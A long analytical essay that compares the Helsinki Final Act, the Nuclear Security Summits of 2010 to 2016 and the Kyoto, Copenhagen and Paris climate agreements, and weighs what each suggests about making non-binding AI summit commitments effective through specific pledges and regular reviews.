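The signatories had agreed to publish the Final Act in every participating state and make it known "as widely as possible". Soviet bloc governments regarded the agreement as a triumph and printed it in their newspapers. Their citizens could now quote an official text signed by their own leader when they complained to the authorities.

On 12 May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to check Soviet conduct against the Final Act and report violations to the West. In Czechoslovakia, the playwright Václav Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka and others issued Charter 77 in January 1977, partly in response to the arrest of members of a rock band. They asked the government to honour rights it had already accepted in the Final Act and the UN's human rights covenants. The government treated spreading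 the document as a political crime.

The groups could not make their own governments listen, so they needed allies abroad. In the United States, members of Congress created a commission to monitor compliance, over the objections of the State Department and the White House. A private American group, Helsinki Watch, later helped set up the International Helsinki Federation, which linked national committees from 1982. Arie Bloed (2023), in *Book Review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, explains that the monitors had information about abuses that Western officials could not get themselves, and that Western governments could raise those cases with Moscow. Human rights groups became, in effect, a participant in the conference alongside the 35 states.

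The review meetings gave Western diplomats a place to use this information. The Final Act provided for a meeting in Belgrade in 1977 that would include "a thorough exchange of views" on how governments had implemented it. Further meetings opened in Madrid in 1980 and Vienna in 1986. The Soviet Union had agreed to this agenda by signing the Act, which weakened its reply that the matter was internal when a delegate named a political prisoner. The conference worked by consensus, so one government could block a critical closing document, but it could not stop the others from putting violations on the record.

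Nobody at these meetings could fine or suspend a government. Criticism can substitute for a penalty only when the government being criticized cares about its reputation or wants something from its critics. The Soviet Union met that condition fairly well, because its leaders had sought the conference for its prestige and hoped for more trade with the West.

### The evidence that it worked

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the fullest case for the Final Act in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), drawing on interviews with dozens of officials and activists on both sides of the Cold War. He argues that the agreement changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. In his view, its norms undermined one-party rule and so contributed significantly to the largely peaceful changes of 1989, though he does not claim that they were the only cause.

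Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* concentrates on the network of activists and how it persuaded governments on both sides to change policy. Snyder suggests that the Cold War ended on 19 January 1989, when the Vienna meeting closed, although the Berlin Wall was still standing. Robert Gates, who served on Ford's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, also came to think that the CSCE had sparked widespread resistance to communist authority. He admitted that the results were very different from what people had expected at the time.

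The evidence is strongest for the early steps in this account. Orlov's group took its name and its task from the Final Act, so the text clearly shaped how some dissidents organised. Monitors' influence on Western diplomacy is also well documented. It is harder to show that Western criticism changed Soviet policy, and harder still to show that the change in policy brought down communist governments.

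Snyder and Bloed disagree about how much activists influenced Soviet policy at the Vienna meeting. During the meeting, the Soviet Union proposed holding a human rights conference in Moscow and invited Helsinki Watch to visit. Snyder sees the activists' direct or indirect influence in the proposal. Bloed thinks she may slightly overestimate it, although he helped set up the Netherlands Helsinki Committee and might be expected to agree with her. He argues that the Soviet government was courting the activists to win Western support for its plan, and people in the movement disagreed about whether the offer was a trick or a real change. The new Soviet leaders had also concluded for themselves that the country could not develop without a different policy on human rights.

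### The case against

For several years the Final Act looked like a failure. Soviet police arrested Orlov within a year of his founding the group, and the authorities had forced it to disband by the early 1980s. After the Belgrade meeting, diplomats could look forward to a second review, but Snyder (2009) writes in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* that repression had made the outlook for the monitors "far bleaker". The agreement may even have harmed some of them by encouraging them to work openly, which made them easy for the state to find. But their arrests also brought more help from abroad. In 1978 the physicist Andrei Sakharov called for an international committee to defend them, which partly inspired the federation of 1982.

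The long delay also makes it difficult to separate the Final Act's effects from those of everything else that happened before 1989. In the *Introduction* to her book, Snyder (2011) lists the usual explanations for the end of the Cold War, including Soviet economic stagnation, the arms race, the personalities of leaders and the actions of East Europeans themselves. A review in American Affairs of the historian Vladislav Zubok's work links the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s to a 45 per cent rise in Soviet foreign debt, and blames Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms for worsening the economic trouble. One of them, a campaign against alcohol, reduced an important source of tax revenue.

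In *The Final Act*, a hostile review of Morgan's book, Francis Sempa gives the credit to geopolitics and President Reagan. He points out that during détente the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, built up its nuclear forces and kept imprisoning dissidents. In his account, Reagan's military build-up and support for anti-communist movements then stretched Soviet resources to breaking point.

Sempa's examples are good evidence that the Final Act did little to restrain the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but they are less helpful on 1989. A government short of money and under military pressure can still shoot protesters, as China's did in June of that year. Pressure explains why Soviet leaders needed to change something, but Gorbachev's choices better explain why they let their allies' governments fall. Morgan believes that Gorbachev had absorbed the values of the Final Act, and Sempa does not. The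 outcome alone doesn't show who is right, since Gorbachev could have reached the same views in other ways.

Albania, the one communist state in Europe that refused to take part at Helsinki, offers a rough comparison. Its one-party rule ended about a year after the revolutions elsewhere, so a communist government could evidently fall without having signed. But Albanians had just watched their neighbours' governments collapse, which makes Albania weak evidence of whether the first revolutions would have happened without the Final Act. Thomas Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, warns against "retrospective determinism", or treating 1989 as bound to happen. The warning applies equally to explanations that credit the economy, Reagan or Helsinki.

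### The five questions applied to Helsinki

The promises were not binding, and the amount of change they required varied by country. By Ford's account, the West had to change nothing, while the human rights provisions required major changes in the East. Outsiders could check whether many of the promises were kept, because they concerned the treatment of named people and the signatories had scheduled a review. Compliance with the human rights provisions was poor for about a decade. A study that measured only compliance in, say, 1982 would have rated the Final Act very low.

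There would still have been dissidents without the agreement, since the Soviet Union had already expelled Solzhenitsyn the year before the signing. The economic crisis would have come too. The Final Act very probably made the opposition better connected and more visible abroad. It may also have made the changes of 1989 earlier or more peaceful, though the evidence for that is much weaker. Neither Thomas nor Snyder goes so far as to argue that communism would have survived without Helsinki.

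One alternative to the Final Act, a binding human rights treaty, already existed. The Soviet Union had ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1973, and it came into force in 1976 with a committee to examine governments' reports. The covenant still needed people to invoke it, and Charter 77 drew on both texts, so the Final Act was not solely responsible for that group. Ford could also have stayed at home, but that would have divided the Western allies and lost the standard that the Final Act provided. The controversy over signing contributed to his defeat in the 1976 election, according to Snyder. Critics had most feared lasting acceptance of Soviet control, which did not happen. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* says that the recognition of borders turned out to be "pro forma" and that the human rights commitments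 were the part that lasted.

### What the AI declarations share with Helsinki

Three features of the Final Act did most of the work, and the AI summits have reproduced them unevenly.

| What helped at Helsinki | What the AI summits have |
|---|---|
| Promises specific enough to compare with particular cases | Few in the governments' declarations; the companies' promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by a set date comes closest |
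| Meetings with the task of reviewing implementation | Regular meetings, but no declaration gives them that task |
| Outsiders with information and a text they could use | Watchdogs that grade companies' pledges, but little comparable scrutiny of governments |

Of the elements missing from AI summit declarations, a review would be the easiest to add. One sentence could commit ministers to spend part of the next summit on what each government had done since the last. Without that commitment, the host decides whether to continue earlier work, as France did when it dropped the work on risk thresholds. A review would also give governments a reason to make checkable promises, though some might respond by promising less.

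Anyone can read the AI declarations online, and a researcher in London or Delhi can criticise them without risking a labour camp. But the Moscow monitors knew the victims and could collect their testimony, while the groups that grade AI companies mostly lack inside knowledge. Employees have it, so their freedom to report what they see matters more than another public scorecard.

The politics of Helsinki would be harder to reproduce. The United States had to change little at home to comply with the Final Act, and it eventually became the strongest critic of governments that broke their promises. In any review of AI commitments, the United States would itself be a main subject because of its companies. The governments most likely to press it, in Europe and elsewhere, have less to offer or withhold than Washington had with Moscow.

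Timing also limits the comparison. Three years after Helsinki, Orlov was in a labour camp and a fair observer could have called the agreement a failure. Bletchley is now about as old as the Final Act was then, so its lack of visible effect on governments' conduct does not prove it will never have one. But by 1978 the Helsinki states had held one review and scheduled another, and citizens were using the text at great personal risk. The AI declarations have neither a review nor a comparable movement behind them, which makes a similar late success less likely.

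## The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016

The AI summits are closest in form to the four Nuclear Security Summits, where leaders of about 50 countries discussed how to keep terrorists from stealing the material for a nuclear bomb. The communiqués were not binding and carried no penalties, but many leaders also brought a specific promise about their own country and reported at the next summit on what they had done about it. The series is therefore a better test than Helsinki of what a non-binding summit can achieve within a few years.

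In Prague in April 2009, President Obama called for the first summit and for an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Their main concern was highly enriched uranium (HEU), which, like plutonium, can fuel a bomb. Producing either material takes a large and expensive industrial plant, so a terrorist group would have to steal it. Some HEU sat, often poorly guarded, at civilian research reactors that the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied to friendly countries. Engineers can convert many of these reactors to low-enriched uranium, which can't fuel a bomb, and ship the old fuel away.

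Laura Holgate led the White House's work on the summits. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, an article written ten years after the last meeting, she recalls that experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but she thought governments lacked the will to take hard and often expensive decisions. The summits were a way to get presidents and prime ministers to take them.

### Pledges by one country, and by several

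The organisers encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that the country would take to improve nuclear security. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) counted 60 of these in 2010, including promises to ratify treaties and open training centres. Many came about because, before the summit, American embassies lobbied their host governments and senior officials called their counterparts to offer encouragement or technical help.

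Governments were less keen on reporting back. Before the Seoul summit they rejected a common form for progress reports, and some resisted having to report on non-binding promises. More than 90 per cent of the participants still filed reports in 2012 and again in 2014. Each government chose what to include, so the reports are hard to compare. But a leader who had made a promise in front of 46 others knew that they would meet again in two years. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) quotes Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, as calling them an "action forcing event".

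From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". Any government could weaken the wording of a communiqué because it required everyone's consent, whereas a gift basket required only the governments that wanted it, and some had as few as three signatories. The pledges varied a good deal in quality. One group committed itself to technical work on producing medical isotopes without HEU, while others mostly described what they were already doing elsewhere.

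In the most ambitious gift basket, made at the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 countries promised to reflect the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) security guidelines in their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. The guidelines are voluntary internationally, but a government that writes them into its regulations makes them binding on its own nuclear operators. The IAEA later circulated the text so that any country could join, and China, India and Jordan brought the total to 38.

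### What the governments did

Two American nonprofits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, kept an independent count of the 2010 pledges. After a year, countries had completed about 60 per cent of them, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), which helped pay for the work. Cann, Davenport and Balza's *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2012) put the figure at about 80 per cent of 67 pledges by March 2012. The 2016 edition gives over 90 per cent for the same date, but counts only 60 pledges. About 54 completed pledges would give roughly either percentage, so the groups may just have changed what they counted as a pledge. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) claimed that countries had carried out more than three-quarters of the over 260 national commitments made across three summits.

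*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) gives a much larger count, more than 935 commitments, because it draws on progress reports and leaders' statements and includes actions such as hosting a workshop. This count measures activity and is weak evidence of how much safer the material became.

The physical results are easier to interpret.

| | Before the summits | During and after them |
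|---|---|---|
| Countries with weapons-usable material | 32 in 2010 | 24 at the end of 2015; 22 in 2018 |
| Material removed to safer storage or eliminated | Nearly 2 tonnes by the end of 2008 | Between 1.5 and 3 tonnes or more by 2016, depending on the count |
| Research reactors converted from HEU | 18 in the five years to 2009 | 9 from 2009 to 2014 |

Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that the number of countries with such material fell from more than 50 to 22. But the higher figure comes from an earlier period, and using it as the starting point would make the summits' achievement look nearly three times as large.

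Removals went faster than before. American programmes had taken since the 1990s to move the first two tonnes, though the pace was already rising by 2008. Reactor conversions, however, halved during the summit years. Tobey points out that more reactors closed in that period, mainly in Russia, and that some of the remaining ones were technically difficult to convert. Even so, 74 civilian research reactors were still running on HEU in 2016.

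### How Ukraine gave up its uranium

*The Hard Cases* (Potter and Nurick, July 2008) examined the places where removal had stalled. Most of the successes until then had come in countries that did not resist much. The paper found "little headway" at Kharkiv in eastern Ukraine, where a physics institute held a large stock.

Less than two years later, the Ukrainian government changed its position. On 6 April 2010, days before President Viktor Yanukovych left for the first summit, its National Security and Defence Council approved the removal of all HEU, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). In Washington, Yanukovych promised to finish by the next summit and to ship out most of the material by the end of 2010.

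The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) describes six operations that removed 234 kilograms in total. The first shipment, 56 kilograms of spent fuel, left Kyiv in May 2010. Three more followed in late December, including 16 kilograms from Kharkiv and 25 from a university in Sevastopol. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine removes bulk of highly enriched uranium* (2010) reports that a flight carrying uranium from Kharkiv left for Moscow on 30 December, a day before the interim deadline, and that the foreign ministry promptly announced that Ukraine was keeping its word. In March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, Ukraine reported that it had finished.

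Ukraine kept a small amount of its highly enriched uranium, as its agreement with the United States allowed (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine*, 2012).

The timing is good evidence that the summits mattered here, since Ukraine decided to give up its highly enriched uranium just before one summit and finished removing it just before another. But Ukraine also got something in return. In *Statement on the Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium From Ukraine*, Obama (2010) mentions low-enriched uranium and nuclear safety equipment, and Washington agreed to help build a new research facility at Kharkiv. Yanukovych had taken office only in February 2010 and was on better terms than his predecessor with Russia, which had to accept the material. The pledge was therefore part of a bargain between governments that were already more willing to make one. The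 summit gave both presidents a reason to close the deal that spring, since failing to do so by then would have been embarrassing.

When Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, in 2014, the uranium had been gone from the university building for over three years. Russia did not need another 25 kilograms, but keeping bomb material there during an armed takeover would have been dangerous.

### How much would have happened anyway

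Few of the other pledges involved such a reversal. At the 2010 summit, Russia promised to take back reactor fuel from several countries that year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia's commitment to remove research reactor fuel in 2010* (2010) reports that much of this was part of an existing American programme, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, for which the administration had already requested money in its budget. When Germany and the United States announced a removal at the 2016 summit, they had been working together on such removals for twenty years (the White House's *Removal of HEU and plutonium from Germany*, 2016). Argentina had already disposed of more than 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and its summit announcement concerned the last four or so (the White House's *Downblending in Argentina*, 2016).

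The organisers even let countries count recently completed actions as house gifts. This makes the fulfilment rates less impressive, since those pledges were already fulfilled when they were made.

Countries that didn't take part in the summits offer a rough check on the summits' effect. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit, so a country could get rid of its HEU without its leader promising to do so at one. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia's summit pledge covered Serbia's fuel, and the attention the summits drew may have helped the whole programme get money and staff.

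The people involved mostly claim that the summits made things happen sooner. Tobey writes that many conversions and removals were "in the works" before the first summit but lacked final approval, mainly for bureaucratic reasons, and that the deadlines got officials to sign. His account is fairly persuasive because he helped run these programmes under President Bush and has no obvious motive to flatter Obama's initiative. The White House makes a surprisingly modest claim, that the progress would "almost certainly not all" have occurred without the summits.

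Speed matters when the danger is theft, because uranium removed from a weakly guarded building three years early cannot be stolen from there during those three years. Neither Tobey nor the White House estimates how much time the typical project gained, a figure that would settle most of the argument about the summits' effect.

### The treaty on the same subject

Governments also had a binding agreement to work with. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly protected civilian material moving between countries. In July 2005 its members adopted an amendment that extended protection to civilian material in storage and use, and to nuclear facilities. The amendment needed 101 ratifications and entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years later. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch ambassador for nuclear security, explains in an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues'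 report that countries took so long because the amendment was practically a new treaty.

Holgate credits the summits with speeding this up, and notes that ratifications quadrupled after 2009. Nederlof's essay includes figures that allow a closer look.

| New ratifications | September 2005 to March 2010 | April 2010 to mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that took part in the summits | 18 | 30 |
| Other countries | 16 | 52 |

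Ratification sped up less among the countries whose leaders had made promises than among other countries, which suggests that the promises were not the main cause. Participants ratified at a rate of about four a year before the summits and, by Cann and colleagues' count, about four and a half a year between the first summit and January 2016. Among the other countries, the rate rose from about three and a half a year to more than six.

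This should not be given too much weight, because almost all the participants had joined by 2018, leaving few still able to do so, and summit governments also lobbied outsiders to ratify. The United States ratified only during the series, when it would have been awkward for the host not to. But parliaments often take years to approve a treaty, so some increase after 2010 was likely in any case. The summits probably brought the amendment into force somewhat earlier, though by less than the quadrupling suggests.

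The binding text is also rather weak. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard whom Tobey quotes, observes that the text tells countries to set national rules but "says nothing about what those rules should say". It has no verification system. The original convention required members to inform the IAEA of their relevant laws, and Nederlof reports that only a small portion of them complied. Yet nine in ten summit participants filed progress reports that no law required. The two groups differ, since the summits included only countries whose leaders had agreed to come, but the contrast makes it hard to argue that governments report on themselves because the law requires it.

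The treaty's advantage is that its members still have duties under it now that the leaders have stopped meeting. The amendment also provided for a conference in 2021 to review how members were carrying out those duties.

### What the summits left out

About 83 per cent of the world's HEU and plutonium belongs to military programmes. The first communiqué said that states are responsible for securing the material in their weapons, but the summits concentrated on civilian material, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes. Tobey's figures put the civilian total at roughly 320 tonnes, so removing even three tonnes reduces it by only about 1 per cent. But tonnage understates the benefit. A thief needs only a few dozen kilograms and will look for the weakest site, so emptying a small reactor in a country with few guards may do more good than removing the same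 amount from a huge store.

Security at the remaining sites improved unevenly. Belgium had attended three summits before it moved to post armed guards at its nuclear facilities, some of which hold HEU. It acted because of the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. In the United States, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through several barriers at the country's main HEU store.

Russia, which has more nuclear material than any other country, boycotted the last summit. Its officials said the agenda had run its course and complained of interference in the work of international organisations. BASIC (2016), a British think tank, thought the real reason was Russia's worsening relations with the West, which is hard to doubt after the annexation of Crimea. Nobody could penalise Russia for staying away, but the boycott had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with the communiqués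 being non-binding, and Russia could have left a binding process too.

### After the leaders stopped meeting

By 2016 the participants were tired of summits. Belgium's chief negotiator compared them to tourists who feel they have already seen the place. The leaders handed the work to five existing bodies, including the UN and the IAEA, with a plan for each. Forty countries also set up a contact group of senior officials to track the promises, a modest version of the secretariat some people propose for the AI summits.

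Countries kept some late pledges after the summits ended. At the last summit, Indonesia and the United States said they intended to eliminate Indonesia's remaining HEU by September 2016 (the White House's *Downblending in Indonesia*, 2016), and Indonesia had none left in August.

The habit of making new pledges ended with the summits. American diplomats spent months trying to carry it over to the IAEA's ministerial meeting in December 2016 and largely failed. In her essay for the 2018 report, Holgate complained that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". At the 2024 ministerial, delegations could not agree on a closing statement. Holgate's recent article puts the number of countries with weapons-usable material at 22, the same as in 2018. The number may have stopped falling because leaders were no longer applying pressure, or because the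 countries willing to give up their material had already done so. The halving of reactor conversions while the summits were still going on suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### The five questions applied to the nuclear summits

The communiqués were vague and full of caveats, but the national pledges were often specific and dated. Anyone could check whether governments had kept the best of them, such as a pledge to ship uranium out of the country. Governments kept most of their pledges, and 80 per cent is a reasonable estimate for the first round.

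The compliance rate overstates the summits' effect. Confidence is fairly high that the summits sped up removals that were waiting for a signature, and moderate that they were decisive in Ukraine. For most of the workshops, training centres and legal updates, the available counts do not show what governments would have done without the summits.

A stronger alternative to the summits was a treaty with precise security standards. But governments had needed more than a decade to bring a vague treaty into force, so they were very unlikely to bring a precise one into force by 2016. The American programmes could also have continued without the summits. They would probably have removed much of the same material more slowly, and Kharkiv might have remained a hard case.

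The summits took up leaders' time and also caused resentment, because the United States chose the guests and left some countries out. A commentary for CSIS suggested that giving the South Korean and Dutch hosts more autonomy might have reduced the sense of exclusion. Holgate lists the resentment among the reasons nuclear security never got the priority many participants had hoped for. The small guest list probably made pledges easier to get but follow-up harder.

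### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors can weigh uranium, so once a country has shipped out its last kilogram, everyone can agree that it has none, and it cannot easily make more. Assessing whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities requires both test results and judgement, and anyone with the model's weights can copy them in an afternoon. If a government promised to clear its territory of a dangerous open-weight model after release, it could not prove that it had done so.

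States also own most nuclear material or closely control whoever does. President Yanukovych could order the uranium removed from Kharkiv. A president at an AI summit usually has no such power over a frontier model, which belongs to a company, quite possibly a foreign one. The dated pledge that AI companies made at Seoul is closer to a house gift, the kind of pledge individual countries made at the nuclear summits, than anything in the governments' declarations, because the companies control what they made promises about.

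The largest difference between the nuclear and AI summits is in what the parties want. The governments at the nuclear summits worried about theft to very different degrees, but one that improved its own security lost little if its neighbour did not. Tobey describes their interests as "coincident, not competitive", and contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where acting alone can be costly. Slowing down AI development alone can be costly too, which is why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It would be much harder to get the United States or China to offer a slowdown as a house gift than it was to get Ukraine to ship out old reactor fuel.

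Some AI promises, however, resemble nuclear security promises. No government wants criminals to steal the weights of its leading companies' models, and a country that protects them better does not fall behind. The same is true of funding a testing institute or reporting serious incidents. A host could ask each leader to bring one such promise with a deadline and report on it at the next summit, without needing anyone else's consent. The Americans got many promises of this kind for the nuclear summits by lobbying through their embassies and offering to help with the work.

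## Climate agreements: the Kyoto Protocol, the Copenhagen Accord and the Paris Agreement

Governments have tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions both with and without penalties, which allows a comparison that Helsinki and the nuclear summits do not. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted binding targets and a penalty for missing them. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political declaration. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but the emissions targets that countries set under it are not binding. On climate, as on AI, acting alone can be costly, because a country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with competitors that do nothing.

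All three agreements came out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose members meet almost every year at a conference called a COP.

### Kyoto's targets and its penalty

At Kyoto, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions for the years 2008 to 2012, in most cases measured against 1990 levels. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent, and Canada and Japan by 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. A country that emitted too much at home could still meet its target by buying spare allowances from another country or by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

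A compliance committee could declare a country in breach. The country then had to write a plan for returning to compliance, and it lost the right to sell allowances. The committee would also deduct the country's excess emissions from its allowance for the next period, with a surcharge of 30 per cent. A country that emitted 550 million tonnes against a five-year allowance of 500 million would lose 65 million tonnes from its next allowance, made up of the 50 million excess and a 15 million surcharge. Like interest on a loan, the surcharge was meant to stop countries from gaining by delaying their cuts.

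The penalty was weak because each country negotiated its own allowance for the next period. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a larger allowance or refuse to accept another target. Kyoto's targets were binding, but its penalties arguably were not. Article 18 of the protocol required a treaty amendment to make the consequences of a breach binding, and governments instead adopted the penalties by an ordinary decision in 2005.

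The committee had more success with record-keeping. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of faults in how the country counted its emissions, and Greece fixed them by the end of the year. The committee later suspended several Eastern European countries for similar faults. Losing access to the market cost some of them money because they had surplus allowances to sell.

### How countries escaped

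The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. In *After Paris*, an essay on what AI summits can learn from the climate talks, Perlo (2025) blames "overly optimistic negotiators" who misjudged what American politicians would ratify.

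Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose to about a sixth above their 1990 level, when its target was 6 per cent below that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target.

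Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting the targets for that period came into force on its last day, 31 December 2020. Any deduction carried over from the first period would have come out of an allowance that had no general legal force until that day.

### What Kyoto changed

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final accounts and finds that all 36 countries that took full part complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets at home and made up the difference with allowances and credits. Perlo writes that many countries fell short of their Kyoto targets, but the accounts do not support this for the countries that stayed in the protocol.

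The 100 per cent compliance rate is weak evidence for binding law, because most of it came from the choice of base year. The economies of Russia and Eastern Europe collapsed soon after 1990, and their emissions had fallen far below their eventual targets before countries negotiated the protocol. Shishlov and colleagues calculated that the 36 countries together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and attributed 2.2 billion of that to surplus allowances of this kind, which critics call "hot air". The compliance rate also excludes the countries that found their targets hardest, because they had left or never joined.

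Economists have estimated the effect of the Kyoto targets on emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), compared countries with and without targets and estimated that a target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Emissions from the country's consumption did not change, because it imported more goods from places without targets. Maamoun, in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019), used the emissions of countries without targets to model what countries with targets would have emitted without them, and also estimated a reduction of about 7 per cent. Almer and Winkler (2017) applied a similar method to major emitters one at a time and found very little evidence of any reduction.

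The Kyoto Protocol therefore most likely reduced domestic emissions modestly, though some of that reduction came from moving emissions abroad. The reduction still has some value, but it is much smaller than perfect compliance would suggest.

### Copenhagen

Governments had hoped to agree on Kyoto's successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. Delegates from more than 190 countries spent most of two weeks deadlocked, and on the last day fewer than 30 leaders took over the drafting. President Obama settled the final terms with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, then announced a deal before most delegations had seen the text.

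The other delegations debated the accord through the night. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some because the text was too weak for countries at risk and some because a small group had written it without them. A COP needs consensus to adopt a decision, so the conference only "took note" of the accord, as governments later did with many of the initiatives in the New Delhi declaration.

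The Copenhagen Accord was under three pages long. In it, leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. Rich countries promised $30 billion for poorer ones over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Countries were to submit their own targets for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and the two annexes for these targets were blank. Earlier drafts had included a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, which the final text left out.

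Most observers called the conference a failure. The director of Greenpeace in Britain likened the city to a crime scene. Critics complained, accurately, that the text had no legal force, no penalty and no overall limit, and that the powerful had drafted it. AI summits draw much the same complaints today.

### From pledges to the Paris Agreement

Within months, countries responsible for about 80 per cent of world emissions, including the United States and China, had submitted targets or planned actions for the Accord's annexes. Neither of those two had a Kyoto limit in force. At Cancún, a year after Copenhagen, the COP formally recorded these pledges, adopted the 2°C goal and agreed on rules for reporting. Only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair overruled it. In 2011 governments decided to negotiate a single agreement for all countries, and in 2013 they asked each country to prepare its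 own contribution to it.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 turned that practice into a treaty. Every party is legally required to submit a national plan every five years and to report on its emissions and progress. The plan must contain a target, but the party only has to "intend" to achieve it. Governments also agreed to aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A committee looks into failures to submit or report, and the treaty requires it to be "non-punitive".

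The Paris Agreement made its procedures binding but not its targets, largely so that the United States could join. President Obama could join without the Senate's approval only if the targets were not binding. On the last day, his negotiators found the word "shall" where they expected "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets, and the French hosts changed it as a drafting error. As at Helsinki, a democracy deliberately chose commitments without legal force. If "shall" had stayed, the agreement could have lost the United States, the largest historical emitter.

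Many countries have not met their binding duty to submit new plans, which were due in February 2025. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in October 2026 that only around two-thirds of countries had submitted one, according to the executive summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so this is a poor record for a legal duty, and worse than the record of voluntary reporting at the Nuclear Security Summits.

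### Strict terms or wide participation

| | Kyoto, first period | Copenhagen | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty with binding targets | Political declaration | Treaty with binding procedures and non-binding targets |
| Penalty for missing a target | Deduction with a 30 per cent surcharge | None | None |
| Share of world emissions covered | About a quarter | About 80 per cent | Nearly all at first; somewhat under nine-tenths without the United States |
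| Depth | Real for Japan and Canada, none for Russia | Each country chose | Each country chooses |
| Result | All who stayed complied; emissions at home perhaps 7 per cent lower | Some large emitters met their 2020 targets, others did not | Slower growth in emissions; the 1.5°C limit will be exceeded |

Kyoto's narrow membership limited its effect on world emissions. As a rough estimate, if its targets lowered emissions by 7 per cent in countries that produced a quarter of the world's total, they lowered world emissions by less than 2 per cent. An agreement covering 88 per cent of emissions would achieve about the same reduction by lowering its members' emissions by an average of 2 per cent. The United States produced around 14 per cent of world emissions at the time. If it had joined and reduced its emissions by the same percentage as the other countries, Kyoto's effect would have been more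 than half as large again.

This calculation shows that a weak agreement with wide membership needs only a small effect to outperform a strict one that the main emitters avoid. It does not establish whether the Paris Agreement has achieved its 2 per cent, and it overstates Kyoto's effect because it ignores emissions that moved abroad.

### What the warming projections show

Each year UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 under governments' current policies, and how much if they also carry out their pledges. Its 2026 report estimates 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Including countries' long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions lowers the estimate to about 2.1°C. UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer limit the overshoot of 1.5°C to a tenth of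 a degree.

Projected warming has fallen since the years before the Paris Agreement, but the size of the fall depends on which earlier estimate is used. The Independent's *UN report* puts the earlier path at about 4°C, while Grist's *2025* (2025) gives roughly 5°C. A draft text at the November 2026 COP put it at more than 4°C, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. The projection for current policies is now 2.8°C, which is 1.2 degrees below a starting point of 4°C and 2.2 degrees below one of 5°C.

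Some of the yearly changes in projected warming have little to do with what governments did. The 2025 projections were 0.3 degrees lower than the year before, but a third of that drop came from a change in UNEP's method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. In 2026, projected warming under the pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C, which UNEP attributed to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

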